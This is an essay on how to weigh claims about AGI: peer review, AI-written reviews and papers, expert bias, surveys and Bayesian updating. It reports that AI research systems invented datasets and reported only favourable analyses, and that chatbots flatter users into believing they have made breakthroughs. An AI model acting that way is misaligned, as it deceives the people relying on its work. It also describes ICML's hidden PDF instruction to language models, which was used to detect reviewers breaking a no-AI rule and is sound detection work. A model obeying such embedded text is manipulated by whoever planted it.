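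Published papers contain many errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. Human experts checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83% of them. "Substantive" included anything that might seriously confuse a reader, so these percentages aren't the share of papers with false conclusions. The program found only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted to test it, so it probably missed many real ones.

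AI systems may already be better than people at finding errors in papers. In *FLAWS* (late 2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors that invalidated papers' main claims. The best model located 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The worst faults in AGI claims are often omissions too. A paper can leave out an ablation or a failed run even if every sentence in it is correct.

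### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

Supporters of unusual routes to AGI often say that reviewers reject their work because it is too original. Some evidence from other fields supports this. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a medical school and assigned proposals to reviewers at random. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals. The team measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of subject terms had never appeared together in the medical literature. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality.

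The random assignment makes it unlikely that novel proposals drew stricter reviewers. But the novel proposals may have been worse on average, and we can't tell from the scores, because nobody knows what all 150 projects would have achieved.

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to research articles published in 2001, counting a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but they took longer to be recognized and had appeared in less prestigious journals. This suggests that editors and reviewers undervalued them, though it could also mean that researchers sent unusual work to less prestigious journals in the first place. The novel papers also varied more in their success, and most of them did not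 end up among the most cited.

Neither study was about AI. They give a reader some reason to be lenient toward an idea that reviewers call too strange, but none to treat rejection as a sign of originality, because reviewers also reject a lot of ordinary bad work.

### Reviews written by AI

Language models now write some peer reviews. In November 2025 the company Pangram analysed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 of them were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some use of AI. Pangram sells the detector it used, so it has an interest in a dramatic result. But when Pangram ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated, so the figure for the whole conference is probably about right.

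The detector can't show who formed the opinion in a review, since someone might read a paper carefully, make notes and have a model turn them into prose. Emi cites the higher scores in AI-generated reviews as evidence that reviewers were leaving the judgement to models too, but careless reviewers might give higher scores anyway. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI, and Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the conference won't punish anyone based on a detector's result alone. The same article reports that reviewers had two weeks to read five papers each, which makes the temptation to use AI easy to understand.

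In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. Reviews written with AI help were more lenient toward weak papers. When the researchers had models write entire reviews, the scores were so close together that they hardly separated good papers from bad. Human reviewers who used AI separated them much better. If scores don't depend on a paper's quality, an acceptance based on them has a likelihood ratio of one, which means it gives a reader no evidence about that quality.

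ICML, another major conference, let reviewers work under a rule that banned AI or one that allowed limited help, then tried to catch those who had agreed to the ban but used AI anyway. It hid an instruction in each PDF telling any language model to include two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 reviewers broke the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. In March 2026 the conference rejected 497 papers because a reviewer responsible for each had broken the ban.

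The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They admit the trick catches only people who paste in the file and copy out the answer, so 1% is a minimum for that group of reviewers. As a result of the check, 497 papers were rejected for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Conferences are also testing whether AI can help. At ICLR 2025, an AI program sent private suggestions to randomly chosen reviewers, for instance when a comment was vague. About 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, and human evaluators preferred the new versions, but the suggestions made no significant difference to acceptance rates. NeurIPS designed a more ambitious trial for 2026. Each participant's papers are randomly assigned to be reviewed without AI, with a chatbot the reviewer can use freely, or with a chatbot and structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews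 without knowing which is which. The conference's description of the trial doesn't include results. Ratings of this kind will be vulnerable to padding. In 2022, Shah's team added useless text to reviews, and readers gave the longer versions higher marks.

### Papers written by AI

The Japanese company Sakana AI had its system AI Scientist-v2 write three papers and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to an ICLR workshop in 2025. Reviewers gave one paper 6, 6 and 7, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. They gave another 3, 4 and 7, and the third 3s throughout. Another machine-written paper got into the main ACL conference on language processing, which is harder to get into than the workshop.

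This was real progress, but one workshop acceptance out of three is weak evidence that a system can do science. Shah and two colleagues found that AI Scientist-v2 and a second system, Agent Laboratory, both invented data sets and reported the results as if they came from the original ones. Both systems also tried several analyses and reported the favourable ones. Reviewers who see only the finished paper can't detect either problem. Shah's team recommends that submissions from such systems include the code and a complete log of the work.

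### Important work that reviewers rejected or never saw

Reviewers have turned down several papers that became standard in AI:

- ICLR rejected the first word2vec paper in 2013, and it appeared in the workshop track instead. Its method of turning words into lists of numbers was soon in use throughout language processing.
- NeurIPS rejected a 2014 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Companies now use the technique routinely.
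- ICLR rejected RoBERTa for its 2020 conference. The paper showed that Google's language model BERT had needed more training, and reviewers saw little novelty in that. It became one of the most widely used models of its time.

Other work never went through review. OpenAI put its 2019 GPT-2 paper, which contained the speculation about language models learning tasks from text, on its own website, and Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* as a web page. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked better within a day than a journal could have checked it in a year.

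These stories are as selective as the famous failed predictions, because nobody retells the story of a paper that deserved to be rejected. Cortes and Lawrence took a fairer sample by tracing 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. More than a third of the rejected papers eventually appeared in other good venues. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at picking out the best. However, citations measure influence, and a paper can be influential even if it is wrong.

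Peer-reviewed arguments about AGI can also be flawed. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* passed peer review, but a reader later found a gap in its theorem. The journal accepted his reply, which shows that errors can be corrected through peer review, but only if someone outside the original process takes the trouble to point them out.

### What review changed for DeepSeek-R1

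DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a preprint, and *Nature* published a revised paper that September after eight experts reviewed it. No widely used large language model had gone through peer review before.

The reviewers asked for details that companies usually leave out, and DeepSeek added more about its training data and safety tests. To address the concern that R1 had seen the test questions during training, it described how it had tried to remove them from the training data and added results on tests that appeared only after the model's release. It also toned down language that made the model sound human. Asked whether R1 had learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, the company said it hadn't done so deliberately, but acknowledged that text from the web would have included some AI output. The paper put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, in addition to about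 $6 million for the model it was built on.

None of this overturned the main result. The reviewers didn't retrain R1, so they had to rely on DeepSeek's account of much of what happened in training. Their reviews led to a more exact claim and more published evidence for it, and the reports are public, so readers can see what concerned them. The paper was about a method for improving reasoning, and its acceptance by *Nature* didn't make it any more likely that R1 was an AGI.

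### How far to change one's mind

Acceptance at a leading conference is decent evidence that a paper is competent and interesting to specialists, and a likelihood ratio of about three is reasonable. It is much weaker evidence that the central result is correct, with a ratio of perhaps one to two, because reviewers miss so many errors. For the claim that a method will lead to AGI, the ratio is close to one, because the reviewers probably weren't judging that claim, even if it appears in the first paragraph.

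A rejection without stated reasons should lower a reader's confidence only slightly. When the reasons are public, they are more useful than the decision. If a reviewer points to a broken step in a proof and the reader can confirm it, the proof has failed, whatever the committee decided. A rejection for lack of novelty gives no reason to think the result is false.

When nobody has reviewed a claim, it matters whether the person making it could have got a review. A large company can find qualified reviewers whenever it likes, and DeepSeek has shown that a company can do this without ruining its business. But companies have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret whether those methods are brilliant or mediocre. Secrecy is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is false, but readers should believe no more than outside tests of the product can show. Such tests can show quite a lot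 about GPT-6 Astra but almost nothing about Integral AI.

An outsider may have tried hard to get researchers to read their theory and failed. Busy researchers ignore nearly all unsolicited theories of intelligence, good or bad, so their silence is almost no evidence about whether a particular theory is right. The theory is still unlikely to be right, because few such theories are, but it hasn't been refuted. The outsider can send a proper paper to TMLR or a conference, where reviewers won't see the author's name or lack of a university affiliation. Refusing to do this for years, or resubmitting without fixing an error that a reviewer identified, is a better reason for doubt than obscurity. If the idea already runs as a program, its author can also enter it in a held-out test, where the score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the theory.

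## Whose word should count, and for how much?

Most people who hear a claim about AGI will never test the program or follow the mathematics, so they have to decide how far to trust the people involved. They can first consider who is making the claim, then find out what other experts think. Both kinds of evidence are weaker than a good test, but they are often available years earlier.

### Signs of a crank

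Physicists receive far more revolutionary theories than they can read. NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) notes that many of the theories on computer bulletin boards are "surprisingly similar in style", which makes a quick test possible. In the 1998 edition, the mathematical physicist John Baez, who created the index, starts every theory at minus 5 points and adds points for its faults.

An author gets 1 point for each statement that is widely agreed to be false, 3 for each logical inconsistency, and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory without making any testable predictions. Many of the other faults concern manners rather than content. An author gets 5 points for each word in capitals, 10 for opening with how long they have worked on the theory, 10 more for stressing that they worked alone, and 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo.

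A polite author whose theory predicts nothing would score 45, while an author with a correct, testable theory who opens by describing twenty years of solitary work and mentions Galileo would score 55. In *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell adapts the list for claims about prime numbers and says it is partly a joke but contains serious signs. Caldwell also subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area, which rewards status directly.

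The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted a way to decide within ten minutes whether a solution to a famous mathematical problem was worth reading. Three of the signs listed by Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, concern presentation: the authors don't use TeX (the standard typesetting program for mathematics), they spend pages on what every expert knows, or they dwell on the philosophical and practical consequences. The other seven concern content, and most of them have an equivalent for AGI:

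| Sign in a mathematical paper | Question to ask about an AGI claim |
|---|---|
| The authors misunderstand the problem | Do they say what they mean by AGI, and does their evidence concern that? |
| The method would also prove something false | Would the same argument have guaranteed success for methods that failed? |
| It conflicts with a known impossibility result | Do they promise a system that learns anything without assumptions? |
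| The wording becomes weaker by the end | Does "AGI" in the headline become "a step towards AGI" in the text? |
| There are technicalities but no new idea | What is the mechanism, once someone replaces the suggestive names? |
| The paper ignores earlier work | Do they know how earlier versions of the idea failed? |
| The techniques seem too weak | Have they gone from a few small puzzles to the whole of intelligence? |

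Aaronson says that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, although he names two leading quantum computing researchers, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, as exceptions. The test must catch far fewer now, because a chatbot can typeset a worthless theory in TeX.

The signs that concern content last longer, but applying them takes expertise. In 2002 three computer scientists proved that a computer can efficiently determine whether a number is prime. A reader of Aaronson's post thought that their paper, which was correct, showed three of the signs, including weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in it.

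Good researchers also make false claims. Aaronson wrote the list after a serious mathematician announced a solution to a well-known problem about networks and then withdrew it because of an error. Three of Aaronson's readers had said the paper looked good. Aaronson praised the mathematician for withdrawing the claim promptly, and it is useful to look for the same behavior in people who claim to have built AGI.

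A list like this can be useful and still reject good outsiders. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 unsolicited theories are sound, and that a list rejects 95% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. About 500 bad theories and 8 good ones pass, so a theory that passes has a 1.6% chance of being sound, up from 0.1%. That helps a lot in deciding what to read. But the list also rejects two sound theories, perhaps only because they were rudely written. It could easily have rejected Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy and had no background in computing.

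### Competent people without a workable idea

Good credentials don't rule out a bad plan. Nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project, and in the 2000s a selection effect probably made bad plans more common. Many of the best AI researchers knew how hard AGI was and chose problems they could solve. Those who still tried to build AGI included plenty of above-average scientists who had underestimated the difficulty, and some started programming before they had a theory of what the program needed to do.

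This explanation relies on personal impressions of who was competent. It also no longer describes the field well, since the richest AI companies now pursue AGI openly and hire leading researchers. But it is still a reason to ask a competent scientist for the mechanism.

Reputation can also distort how people read an argument. Armstrong and colleagues warn of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is impressive in one way is impressive in others. They suggest reading a non-expert's prediction without knowing who wrote it or, failing that, imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the argument seems better or worse when the name changes, the reader is responding to the name. The effect works in the other direction too, but a foolish belief about one subject doesn't refute good work on another. Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a method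 of copying DNA, also denied that HIV causes AIDS.

Chatbots have made sincere mistakes more common. By 2025 a growing number of people had come to believe, after long conversations with a language model, that they had made a scientific breakthrough. The models tend to agree with their users, and they know enough science to make the agreement convincing. Someone in this position can try some fairly cheap checks:

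1. Give the theory to a different model, in a new account with its memory turned off, and present it as somebody else's work. Decide beforehand how much the answer will count. Don't show the criticism to the first model, which will probably explain it away.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish what it predicts, and then run the experiment most likely to prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version of the idea, with the results, before asking scientists to read it.

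The first check is the least reliable, because a model's verdict may follow the tone of the request and be too kind or too harsh. The second suits claims about AGI well, because somebody who has found the secret of general intelligence should be able to write a program that does something other programs can't. It would be too strict for some other science. Darwin, for example, mostly explained observations that people had already made.

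### What interests do to evidence

Nearly everyone who speaks about AGI has a stake in what people believe about it. Companies raise money by persuading investors that they are close, and Nvidia sells more chips if its customers believe AGI is close. A critic who has dismissed language models for years would be embarrassed if they became AGI, and some critics, such as Yann LeCun, run companies betting on another method. Groups that warn about the dangers of AGI find it easier to attract donations and attention when people expect it soon. University researchers can rarely afford to train the largest models, so they have a reason to hope that progress depends on new ideas instead.

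To show how much interests can matter, Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company-funded analyses may still have been right, since the companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs or left unfavourable results unpublished. But a reader learns less from a favourable conclusion if the funder would nearly always have produced one.

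Suppose a company would claim to know how to build AGI 90% of the time if it did know, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Its claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence. If a laboratory with nothing to gain would make the same claim 90% of the time when it was true and only 15% of the time when it was false, the ratio would be 6. The company's interest makes its claim less informative, but doesn't make it evidence that the claim is false. The sensible response is to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty, such as a held-out test.

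Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. The ARC Prize Foundation had presented its games as proof that AGI didn't exist yet, so it had little to gain by calling GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on them a milestone.

In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects this is usually the case. One partial answer is to look for facts that people with opposed interests accept. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed about which harness was fair, but a reader can use the scores from both without deciding which of them to trust.

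The people with the most to gain from a claim may also know the most about it. OpenAI's staff had a model more capable than Astra before the public had heard of it, so an employee's optimism might have come from experiments nobody else had seen, or from owning shares in the company. Outsiders can't tell which from the employee's confidence, but the employee could help by forecasting the result of a named test, with a deadline a few months away. Several correct forecasts would be good evidence of inside knowledge.

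### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman wanted to know how a non-expert can choose between two experts who disagree. The non-expert can't check their main claims, so Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give and how well they answer each other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications;
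- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Someone who can't follow an argument can still notice whether an expert answers objections. For example, van Rooij did not answer Guerzhoy's objection to her theorem in her 2026 announcement. That counts only slightly in his favour, because a press announcement is a poor place for a technical reply.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that skilled debaters will give smooth answers whether they are right or not. He also thinks people can't apply the other tests properly without a good deal of expertise. In his view the tests mostly help us extend trust from sources we already trust to new ones, so if we start by trusting the wrong people, we will go on to trust others associated with them.

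The problem is especially serious when people count experts. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe hypothesis H, for example that a certain method will lead to AGI. Goldman multiplies their probabilities to get a combined likelihood ratio:

*[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, not H)]*

*P(X | H)* is the probability that X believes the hypothesis if it is true, and *P(Y | X, H)* is the probability that Y also believes it, given that it is true and X believes it. The denominator gives the same probabilities for a false hypothesis. If X believes the hypothesis 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, X's opinion has a ratio of 2. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same opinion independently, their combined opinions have a ratio of 4. But if Y just copies X, both of Y's probabilities are 1 and the ratio stays at 2, no matter how many other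 people also copy X.

If expert Y agrees with expert X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. Experts on AGI often read the same papers, discuss the same benchmark results and work with each other's former students, so a long list of signatures may contain only a few independent judgements. Levy points out that some dependence is healthy, because scientists have to rely on one another's results, and that an outsider can rarely tell how much is too much.

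Track records avoid most of these difficulties. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction when the day comes. Goldman argues that someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have knowledge that the rest of us lack. For AGI, it is hard to find a track record on the right question.

### Which questions experts can answer

Some studies of experts had found poor judgement in fields such as clinical psychology, while others had found good judgement in fields such as physics. The psychologist James Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, concluded that the difference came largely from the tasks. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce his list of what helps experts judge well: the task repeats, the problem is fairly predictable, experts can break it into parts, and they find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler, in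 *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be quick and accurate.

An AI researcher can therefore be a real expert on one question about AGI and little better than anyone else on another:

| Question | What feedback have experts had? | How much is their opinion worth? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to training lower a model's loss? | Results from many runs, often within days or weeks | A lot, if they have run similar experiments |
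| Will any model pass this benchmark next year? | Some, but the models and tests change quickly | A moderate amount |
| Will this method lead to AGI? | Only about early steps | Not much without an argument |
| In what year will AGI exist? | Almost none about the event itself | Little, even from a famous expert |

Mizrahi is more sceptical and argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. That is too pessimistic for the first row, where experts can learn from their mistakes, but it may be about right for the last row.

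Experts can do better by turning a hard question into easier ones. Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking experts to build a simple model and then relying on the model. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has done this for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model forecast this milestone from measurements of the length of programming tasks AI could complete. The measurements can be checked, but someone still has to judge what task length would indicate an Automated Coder, and an error in that judgment could move the forecast by years.

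### What the surveys asked

Surveys collect many opinions at once, but the headlines tend to leave out the wording:

| Who answered | What they were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, for a report of March 2025 | Whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Experts on a forecasting panel, April and May 2026 | When most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
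| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same question | Median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | Whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expected it |
| US adults, August 2026 | The same question | 39% expected it |

The first result comes from a report by AAAI (2025), the main American society for AI research. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the question, since "current AI approaches" covers more than language models. The phrase is also ambiguous. A respondent who thought AGI needed a new memory system might have said no, while another might have counted the memory system as part of scaling.

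*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were from universities and 19% from companies. Respondents could choose which parts of the survey to answer, and only 36% answered the part covered in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. If the same share answered the part on AGI, the 76% represents about 130 people who were interested enough to reply. Their doubts deserve attention, but they don't establish what the whole field thinks.

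The panel's results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The report's definition of AGI is demanding. A system on sale must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, without exception, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

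The median date of 2050 also applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. So "experts expect AGI by 2050" is slightly more optimistic than what the experts said.

Asking forecasters to predict the panel's opinion can cause confusion too. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers found that it had misinterpreted a question of this kind. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will describe progress as rapid would answer 30%, which doesn't mean the forecaster sees a 30% chance of rapid progress.

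Superforecasters have better track records than most experts, though they earned them by forecasting geopolitical events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, and that they stayed accurate for several years. Their skill at estimating probabilities probably carries over to AI to some extent, but nobody has yet been able to score a forecast about AGI several decades ahead.

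Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares the company's staff with the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap between the staff's 91% and the public's 39% is mainly a disagreement about the future. The staff may have seen trends the public hadn't. They may also have joined Anthropic because they expected rapid progress, and they benefit if customers and investors expect it too. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the 91% includes only employees who responded.

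A bigger sample wouldn't help. Anthropic (2026) earlier polled nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and found 64% were afraid of losing jobs to AI. The poll measures public opinion accurately, but 52,000 people who have never trained a model know no more about training than 500 do.

### Answers that events have tested

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May the evaluation group METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the experts', with more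 than seven months of the year left.

The panel's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, its superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, though they may do so less than 80% of the time. The later dates therefore look too cautious. This suggests that the panel underestimated short-term progress, but one benchmark isn't enough to correct all its other forecasts.

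The AAAI answer is harder to test because it has no deadline. According to The Decoder, the report's panel of 24 researchers supported its doubts by listing weaknesses in AI systems, including long-term planning, causal reasoning and continual learning. Astra's success at exploring unfamiliar games weakens the argument about planning. It provides little evidence about whether a model can keep learning for months, and the respondents could still be right that this needs a new approach.

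Anthropic's staff now have better evidence for their answer than they had in August. AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an achievement most mathematicians would rank with Nobel-winning work in other subjects. But someone who meant a discovery in chemistry or medicine could reasonably say the forecast hasn't come true yet.

Researchers are also testing whether AI can match the superforecasters. In February 2026 the institute published a survey about when this would happen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the survey's summary gives a very different picture from the full report. Good Judgment works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but readers can check its claim by reading both. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) has since reported a statistical tie between ten professional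 forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. A year earlier, the people had been far ahead. AI systems may therefore soon be worth consulting as forecasters, at least about events a few months away.

### When forecasters change their minds

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who have made several predictions. In 2025, only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date for AGI closer. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it closer.

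Tracking the same people's answers over time is better than comparing averages, because *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that an average can change just because different people replied. The institute avoided this problem for one question, on how important AI will be by 2040, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered it twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. A headline saying that experts had become more impressed by AI would be true, but readers wouldn't learn from it how few participants had changed their minds very much.

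Larger changes came later in the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

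A change this large shows that the forecasters were surprised and had given too little probability to what happened, but it doesn't show that the new date is right. If ten people change their minds because of the same laboratory's results, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate discoveries would be.

Forecasters who change their minds are not necessarily less credible. Two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later in 2025, even though their group was known for warning about imminent AGI and had little to gain from the change. That is some evidence that they follow the data. Repeated changes in the same direction would be more worrying, because a forecaster who can predict that next month's news will bring their date closer should move it now. It is reasonable to ask any forecaster who has just changed their mind which observation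 led to the change and what would reverse it.

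## How can the evidence be combined into a probability?

Someone who changes their mind about a claim after a new result should be able to explain why they changed it by that much. Bayes' rule lets them do this, using a starting probability and, for each piece of evidence, a likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is quick, but choosing the numbers is much harder and is where most mistakes happen.

### Bayes' rule

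The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. If *H* is the claim and *E* is a new piece of evidence, then

*odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)*

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

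Suppose a company claims that its new design, which keeps consulting a special memory, will lead to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader starts with a probability, called the prior, of 1 in 200, and then learns three things:

- The company reports a good score on a public benchmark. The reader thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the ratio is 3.
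- Outsiders confirm the score on held-out tasks. Given the public score, the reader puts the chances at 80% and 10%, a ratio of 8.
- Outsiders replace the special memory with an ordinary network, and the score hardly changes. The chances are 10% and 60%, a ratio of 1/6.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 1 in 200 | Prior of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.5% | 10% |
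| Good public score | 3 | 1.5% | 25% |
| Confirmed on held-out tasks | 8 | 10.8% | 73% |
| Memory not responsible | 1/6 | 2.0% | 31% |

With the lower prior, the odds start at 1 to 199. The two good results multiply the odds by 24, and the ablation then divides them by 6, which leaves 4 to 199.

The last column uses the same evidence with a prior of 1 in 10. Two readers can therefore agree about every experiment and still end up at 2% and 31%, without either miscalculating. Their priors differ because they compared this claim with different past claims, so to reach agreement they would have to discuss which comparisons are appropriate rather than argue more about the benchmark.

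The ratio for the ablation is also debatable. If the memory contributed nothing to the score, the score was never evidence for the memory, and the ablation should arguably cancel the whole factor of 24. Using 1/6 allows for the possibility that the ablation was misleading, as an ablation was for the Tiny Recursive Model, or that the memory matters on harder tasks. A reader who thought both unlikely would choose a smaller ratio and end up close to the original 0.5%.

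### Counting evidence twice

The ratio of 8 for the held-out test was conditional on the public score. If the hidden tasks had been near copies of the public ones, almost any system that did well on the public tasks would have done well on the hidden ones, whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio would have been close to 1.

News reports that repeat one source count as a single piece of evidence, as do experts who copy each other. Suppose the reader sees the public score in the company's announcement, a newspaper and an investor's newsletter, and counts a ratio of 3 each time. The odds rise by a factor of 27 and the probability goes from 0.5% to 12%. The ratio should be counted only once, so the correct figure is still 1.5%. Scores on three similar benchmarks together justify a factor of more than 3, but usually far less than 27.

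Publicity can also make lucky results look like stronger evidence than they are. If 1,000 groups try to build something like AGI and each has a 1% chance of getting an impressive result by luck, about ten will get one. Those ten make the news, while hardly anyone hears about the rest. A reader who sees one of the ten may conclude that the method is probably sound, because luck would produce such a result only 1% of the time.

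Whether that is right depends on all the groups that tried. If 5 of the 1,000 groups had a sound method and all five got the result, the news would include about 15 successes, and a third of them would be real. If only one group in 10,000 has a sound method, about 1% of the successes are real. So the prior has to be based on all attempts, including unreported ones. The same applies when a company tries 100 versions of a system and publishes the best one.

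A fresh test helps a great deal. If the ten lucky groups repeat their experiments on new tasks and each still has a 1% chance of a fluke, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them succeeds again.

### Multiplying stages

Another way to reach a probability is to list the steps that have to happen and multiply their probabilities. A route to AGI might require that funding continues, that the method keeps improving with scale, that somebody solves long-term memory, that the system becomes reliable, and that it works outside the laboratory. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is 17%. At 90% each, it is 59%. People could describe either 70% or 90% as "probably", so a small difference in the estimate for each step can more than triple the result.

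Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total probability of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

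Yudkowsky's first objection, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes, is that each probability must assume that the earlier stages went well. Someone who imagines Trump surviving four stages should also imagine how much they would have learned about him by then. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* infers that this meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Silver's method would have given him 25% for the two remaining stages.

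He also thinks that people update too little on successes they have only imagined, and that they overlook other ways of reaching the goal. Because people are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95%, an author can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. For example, ten steps at 70% each multiply to less than 3%.

To illustrate the first objection, suppose there is a 50% chance that today's methods are basically right. Each of the five steps has a 95% chance of happening if they are and a 45% chance if they aren't, so each has a 70% chance overall. But the chance that all five happen is 40%, more than twice the 17% you would get by multiplying the five 70% chances together, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

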